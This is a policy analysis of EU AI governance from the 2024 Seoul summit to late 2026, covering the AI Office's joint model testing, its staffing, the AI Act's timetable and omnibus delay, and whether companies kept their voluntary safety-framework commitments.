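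Seah and colleagues focused more on these methods than on the models' scores, and identified the models only by letters. They found that agents can have trouble with sensitive data even when nobody is attacking them. The institutes of Singapore and South Korea followed up on their own with *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), which tested agents for five kinds of leak in 12 routine tasks, such as employee onboarding.

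What the AI Office added is less clear, although the contributors include Simon Möller, who had joined the Office's safety unit from Google. In the part on fraud and leaks, France supplied one of the data sets and ran its own variations of the tests, as did South Korea, while Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks. English and French were the only official EU languages among the nine languages.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines each member's role in all three exercises. It gives the Office as its example of "execution without design", meaning that the Office ran tests that others had devised. The role is modest but useful for an office that now has to evaluate models under its own powers.

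The exercises also avoided most of the confidentiality problem, because the fraud and leak tasks came largely from public data sets and one of the two agents was an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Companies would have more reason to worry about a regulator's presence if the members shared what they learn from unreleased models, but the joint tests did not require that.

### New names and a narrower purpose

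The UK institute, the US institute and the international network all dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. The UK institute became the AI Security Institute in February, according to Longterm Wiki's *EU AI Office*. Later that year, the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The network took a new name in December, at a meeting in San Diego. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK's new role as the network's coordinator. The AI Office still has an "AI Safety" unit, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*.

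The new name fits the work fairly well, because the joint tests had been about methods from the start. But the members' aims have diverged. NIST (2026) wrote in February that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, as well as for high scientific standards.

The members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a machine learning conference, and completed their first guide to good practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guide is meant for outside evaluators. It covers how to choose a benchmark, make results comparable, and bring out what a model can really do, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). UK AISI also lists papers by the Singaporean, Canadian and French institutes on open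 questions in testing, but none by the AI Office.

The guide is voluntary, but it could influence how the EU enforces a binding duty in the AI Act. The Act requires state-of-the-art testing, and the Office has to decide which methods qualify. The guide would be an obvious reference because experts from ten governments have agreed on it.

### Staff and technical capacity in 2026

The Office took 18 months to find a head for its safety unit. *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in December 2025 that the post had gone to Delescluse, an official with two decades of experience in digital policy. The post of lead scientific adviser was still vacant then. It later went to Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor who studies how to verify that autonomous systems behave as intended (University of Oxford, *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead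 Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*).

In her reply to Müller, Virkkunen said the Office had more than 140 people, the number planned in 2024. Over 40 worked in the safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave a slightly lower figure in July. A few days later, ABC News reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Probably not all of them joined the safety unit, because the New York Times still put it at about 40 people in late September. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reported plans to hire another 53 people, partly to centralise enforcement.

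The UK institute had around 250 employees in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer. That is more than twice as many technical staff as the Office's whole safety unit had a year later, even though the UK institute, unlike the Office, has no law to enforce.

The Office can make up part of the difference with outside help. In June 2026, the Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The panel can alert the Office to a systemic risk, and an alert can lead the Office to evaluate a model. The Office began with requests for information, which need fewer specialists than evaluations do. It sent the first on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

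## What EU officials said about binding rules, and what followed

More than two years before the AI Office sent those requests, the EU had a chance to present its new law to the leaders at the Seoul summit. The EU's speaker was almost certainly Věra Jourová, the Commission's vice-president for values and transparency.

### Who represented the EU

The European Commission's weekly schedule of commissioners' engagements, *Calendrier du lundi 20 mai 2024 au dimanche 26 mai 2024* (2024), lists a speech by Jourová to the summit by video link on 21 May. The schedule shows only what the Commission planned, but the Italian government's introduction to *President Meloni’s video message to the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) mentions an unnamed Commission vice-president among the participants. The schedule includes the summit for no other vice-president, which suggests that Jourová did take part.

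The Commission may have decided on this late. On 29 April, an EU spokesperson said that Jourová, Thierry Breton and Margrethe Vestager, the three commissioners most involved in technology policy, would not attend, according to Reuters' *Second global AI safety summit faces thorny questions, less crowd* (2024). The spokesperson may have meant only that none of them would travel to Seoul.

*Prime Minister Kishida's Participation in the AI Seoul Summit Leaders' Session*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records that the leaders met online from 8:30 p.m. to 10:12 p.m. Japanese time. That was early afternoon in Brussels, where the telecommunications ministers had convened at ten that morning, so Jourová could probably have announced that the AI Act had passed. The Commission does not appear to have published her remarks, so it is unclear whether she compared the Act with the companies'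 promises.

Even less is known about the ministers' session in Seoul the next day. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji’s participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, and the UK government's list of participants, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), both include the Commission but don't name its representative. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) refers only to the "Ministers" of 27 countries and "the representative of the European Union". Jourová had meetings in Paris that day and Breton had speeches to give in Brussels, so the representative was probably a civil servant. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had attended the Bletchley Park summit in person six months earlier.

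### How officials presented the Act that week

Officials mostly talked about the Act to audiences in Europe. Belgium held the Council's rotating presidency, so its ministers spoke for the Council on 21 May. Petra De Sutter called the day historic, according to the public summary of the meeting. Brussels Signal (2024) reported that Mathieu Michel, the Belgian secretary of state for digitalisation, told the press that the Act stressed "trust, transparency and accountability" while letting the technology flourish and boost European innovation. Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, posted on X from the ministers' meeting that Europe was "speaking with one voice on AI", and joked that the voice was not cloned.

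EU officials also called the Act the first of its kind and hoped it would set a global standard. A government could agree with all of this praise and still prefer voluntary commitments at home. None of the officials quoted by Brussels Signal mentioned the promises companies were making in Seoul on the same day.

In September 2023, a member of the European Parliament who had just visited Washington told Axios (2023) that the White House's voluntary commitments from AI companies were a good start but would "not suffice". The EU had once relied on a code of conduct against misinformation on social media, and had taken six or seven years to conclude that "hard rules are necessary". This is a better argument for a law than being the first to pass one, because it draws on the EU's experience with a voluntary scheme. The parallel is not exact, because misinformation was already widespread when the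 EU tried its code, whereas the Seoul commitments mostly concern dangers that companies are supposed to catch before anyone is harmed.

Jourová was more cautious about what a law could do. On a panel in Davos in January 2024, she said that the EU's regulation "cannot stand alone" and that it also needed investment, partnerships with companies, sandboxes and technical standards (World Economic Forum, 2024).

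Most of those who compared the law with the promises in the week of the summit were journalists. In an overview of AI initiatives carried by Nordot (2024), the reporter wrote that the Act alone was "actual law", so companies could face fines. The reporter expected the Act to start applying in June 2024 and its rules for general-purpose models in May 2025, but both dates were too early. SiliconANGLE (2024) put the two events in one headline, *EU greenlights AI Act as tech giants commit to responsible model development*. The Next Web's *New global AI safety commitments echo EU’s risk-based approach* (2024) suggested that the EU was leading by example.

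Stieffatre went further in *At AI Seoul Summit, Member States and internet multinationals make safety commitments*, writing that "increasingly consistent legislation" had forced the 16 companies to manage their risks. The timing makes that hard to believe of all 16. Anthropic published its first safety framework in 2023, before the EU's negotiators had finished the Act, and OpenAI published its first that same year, within days of the provisional agreement. The prospect of the law may well have encouraged some of the other companies.

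### The Commission's own voluntary scheme

The Commission was also running its own voluntary programme, the AI Pact, to encourage companies to prepare for the Act before its rules applied. Lucilla Sioli, then the Commission's director for AI, told a business conference in Brussels on 15 May 2024 that more than 400 companies had signed up and that the Commission held a workshop for them every month. According to Nordot, she presented the Pact as a sandbox in which businesses could see whether the rules were fit for purpose, not as a way of enforcing them.

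In September 2024, the Commission announced that more than 100 companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed the Pact's pledges, which were not legally binding. Meta and Apple were not among these first signatories. Each signatory promised at least to adopt a strategy for complying with the Act, identify which of its systems were likely to count as high-risk, and teach its staff about AI.

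The Pact shows that the Commission saw some value in voluntary action, which it used to fill the time before the Act's duties began. But a company that lost interest in the Pact would still have to comply with the Act once its rules applied, while the Seoul commitments are followed by no such deadline unless some law covers the same matters.

The Commission supported the G7's voluntary Hiroshima code of conduct as a complement to the Act for companies outside the EU. Von der Leyen said that the EU was contributing to global "AI guardrails" by doing so.

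### The case for commitments without a law

The British government made the fullest case for waiting. In a speech in October 2023, Rishi Sunak said that the UK would not rush to regulate, because governments could not write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. At the end of the Seoul summit, his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said that the agreements opened "Phase Two" of the work on AI safety and that better science would support a shared approach in future (quoted in Jackson, 2024, *AI Seoul Summit*). Jackson expected the safety institutes to show progress in testing by the next summit, so that governments could then move on to discussing regulation.

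Other leaders wanted to leave room for national differences. Fumio Kishida, Japan's prime minister, told the leaders' session that international governance was urgent, but the measures he described, the Hiroshima code and Japan's guidelines for business, were voluntary. Meloni wanted global governance mechanisms that respected "the various approaches implemented in single national realities". On the same day, the EU gave final approval to the AI Act, a common law for Italy and the 26 other member states.

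Many companies and some governments also feared that binding rules would make Europe less competitive. France and Germany had opposed parts of the Act for that reason before the final agreement. In September 2026, industry leaders at a G20 innovation summit were still criticising the EU's approach, according to Axios (2026).

The United States offers the best recent evidence that voluntary arrangements can produce real scrutiny. By September 2026, the Trump administration had a voluntary framework for reviewing some advanced models before release, under which officials could have access for up to 30 days. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, confirmed that the administration had reviewed the company's Astra model. The process was voluntary, he told Axios, "but we of course did it". The government thus got early access to a frontier model without a law requiring it. However, the White House does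 not plan to publish the framework, so outsiders cannot tell how thorough the reviews are or what happens if officials find a problem. Altman's "of course" also suggests that a large company may find it hard to refuse a government it depends on, which would make the arrangement less than fully voluntary.

Critics of the Seoul commitments questioned who would decide what was dangerous and what would happen if companies failed to keep their promises. Fran Bennett, interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, thought it was a problem for companies to determine what is dangerous and then choose what to do about it. She wanted regulation, with institutions that would set limits from the perspective of the people affected. Joseph Thacker, an engineer at the security company AppOmni, told Jackson that he "didn’t see any mention of consequences" in the text. He thought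 the real test would be whether the companies followed through.

### What happened to the law

The Act's rules took effect in stages, and the 2026 revision known as the digital omnibus moved two of the later dates:

| Date | What applies from then on |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act is in force, but almost none of its duties apply |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
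| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties, including fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| December 2027 | Main rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment (originally August 2026) |
| August 2028 | Main rules for high-risk AI in products such as machinery (originally August 2027) |

The Commission could not fine a model provider until more than 26 months after the vote of 21 May 2024. For a year of that time, providers of new models had legal duties that the Commission could not enforce. The companies in Seoul had promised to publish their frameworks in under nine months, so supporters of voluntary commitments were right that these are faster, at least in their promised timing.

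The Commission proposed the omnibus in November 2025. In the explanatory part of the proposal, the European Commission (2025) said it wanted to strengthen European competitiveness and reduce the regulatory burden on citizens, businesses and public bodies, while keeping the highest standards. It also wanted to delay the high-risk rules because the technical standards companies needed to comply with them were late. The Commission wanted to link the start of those rules to when the standards were ready, with a latest date for each of the two groups of systems. The adopted law has the same two dates.

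The omnibus took effect six days before the first high-risk rules would have applied. Companies that had prepared on time gained little from it, and people whom high-risk systems assess, such as job applicants, must wait another 16 months for protection. Amnesty International had complained before the vote that the Act neglected basic human rights principles, and the delay can only have strengthened that view.

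The EU kept its original timetable for the most capable models, which are the ones the 16 companies made promises about. The EU can postpone a binding legal duty, but the Commission has to propose this in public and the Parliament and the Council have to agree, whereas a company can rewrite its own safety framework whenever it likes.

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have fined any provider or opened formal proceedings against one under the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The AI Office's requests for information in August are its first known use of its powers. Four months is too short to call this weak enforcement, given the steps that must come before a fine. The Act's main advantage over the Seoul commitments is that it can penalize failure to comply, but no one has yet seen it do so over a frontier model.

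### What happened to the companies' promises

The companies' clearest obligation was to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025. METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, compared the published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which it updated during 2025. It found frameworks from twelve companies, including ten of the 16 original signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The other two were Magic and Nvidia. METR listed none from the remaining six signatories: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai.

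Ten of the 16 companies kept their promise, more than a sceptic might have predicted given that there was no penalty for breaking it. The ten include most of the leading Western developers. Amazon and xAI only just made the deadline, publishing their frameworks on the day the summit opened. xAI's was a draft that covered only future models. The company said it would issue a revised version within three months but took about six.

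A company can also publish a weak framework. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk, scored the same twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people, covering how companies identify, analyse and treat risks and govern the whole process. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

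The criteria are stricter than the text the companies had signed, so these low marks do not mean that the companies broke their word. But some of the gaps do concern the commitments directly. Companies generally did not quantify how much risk they would tolerate or specify the capabilities at which they would pause development. Without a stated point for pausing, outsiders cannot tell when a company should have held a model back as promised.

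At least one model has also been the subject of a public dispute. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published detailed safety information only some weeks later. In August, *Time* magazine reported that 60 British parliamentarians had signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them. Nobody had the authority to settle the dispute, and it was left unresolved.

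The Code of Practice has partly closed this gap in the EU. IBM and Mistral AI are not on METR's list but have signed the whole Code, so if either offers a model with systemic risk in the EU, it must give the AI Office a framework. EU law may eventually secure the frameworks from these companies that the summit did not, although the public might see only a summary.

### How the EU's language changed

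In the first months after Seoul, commissioners still presented the Act mainly as a protection. When it entered into force in August 2024, EU Reporter quoted Vestager as saying that the European approach "puts people first" and that the Act would help ensure that the use of AI respected EU rules. In October, shortly before she left office, she wanted Europe to adopt AI faster in industry and the public sector but warned against demands to give up its safety and privacy standards (Crofts and Newman, 2024, *Beware ‘whatever it takes’ approach in policing AI revolution, EU’s Vestager warns*).

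By the Paris summit, the emphasis had shifted to investment. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, von der Leyen said past summits had laid the groundwork for AI safety, but this one was "focused on action". She announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI in Europe, of which industry and investors had pledged €150 billion. She spent only a few sentences on the AI Act, defending it as a single set of safety rules for 450 million people in place of 27 national ones. She then added that "we have to cut red tape" and promised to do so.

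Von der Leyen did not mention the companies' deadline for publishing their safety frameworks, which fell in the same week. Her colleague Henna Virkkunen, however, had the Code of Practice on her programme in Paris, according to the European Commission's *Executive Vice-President Virkkunen participates in AI Action Summit* (2025).

EU officials were already concerned about innovation in May 2024, when Michel praised the Act on those grounds. During the week of the Seoul summit, officials presented the Act itself as good for innovation. But in Paris, the Commission's president conceded that the EU's rules needed to become easier, nine months before the Commission proposed the omnibus.

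António Costa, president of the European Council, was more assertive when he addressed the UN Security Council on 25 September 2025. He called for international regulation as ambitious as the AI Act, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline* of AI summits. That went beyond anything the EU had signed in Seoul. Less than two months later, the Commission proposed delaying part of the law Costa had used as his standard. The two positions are compatible, because the delay did not affect the most capable models, but the proposal made his call less persuasive.

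EU officials favoured the word "guardrails" in 2026. Magnus Brunner, the commissioner for internal affairs and migration, told a technology conference in San Francisco in April that the Act provided the guardrails needed to build trust. Axios' *Inside Europe's AI playbook* (2026) noted that Europe hoped to attract investors with rules that may be stricter than America's but are the same in every member state. "Guardrails" is a convenient word in diplomacy because it covers both laws and promises. Von der Leyen had already used it in 2023 for the voluntary Hiroshima code.

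The EU also gave more priority to working with governments that had taken a different approach. On 10 June 2026, it agreed with South Korea, the host of the 2024 summit, to conclude a cooperation arrangement on AI. Later that month, at the G7 summit in France, von der Leyen called for closer cooperation with the United States so that people would adopt AI faster and companies would introduce powerful models safely, ICTbusiness reported in *G7 Summit Brought US-EU AI Cooperation into Focus*. In September, Virkkunen told Axios that the EU was still discussing with its G7 partners how to approach the subject.

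Jourová, by then out of office, returned to it in June 2026 in a Czech magazine article titled *Čekáme na AI Černobyl, ale nemusíme* ("We are waiting for an AI Chernobyl, but we don't have to"). According to the subtitle, Europeans are not the only ones who are cautious about AI.
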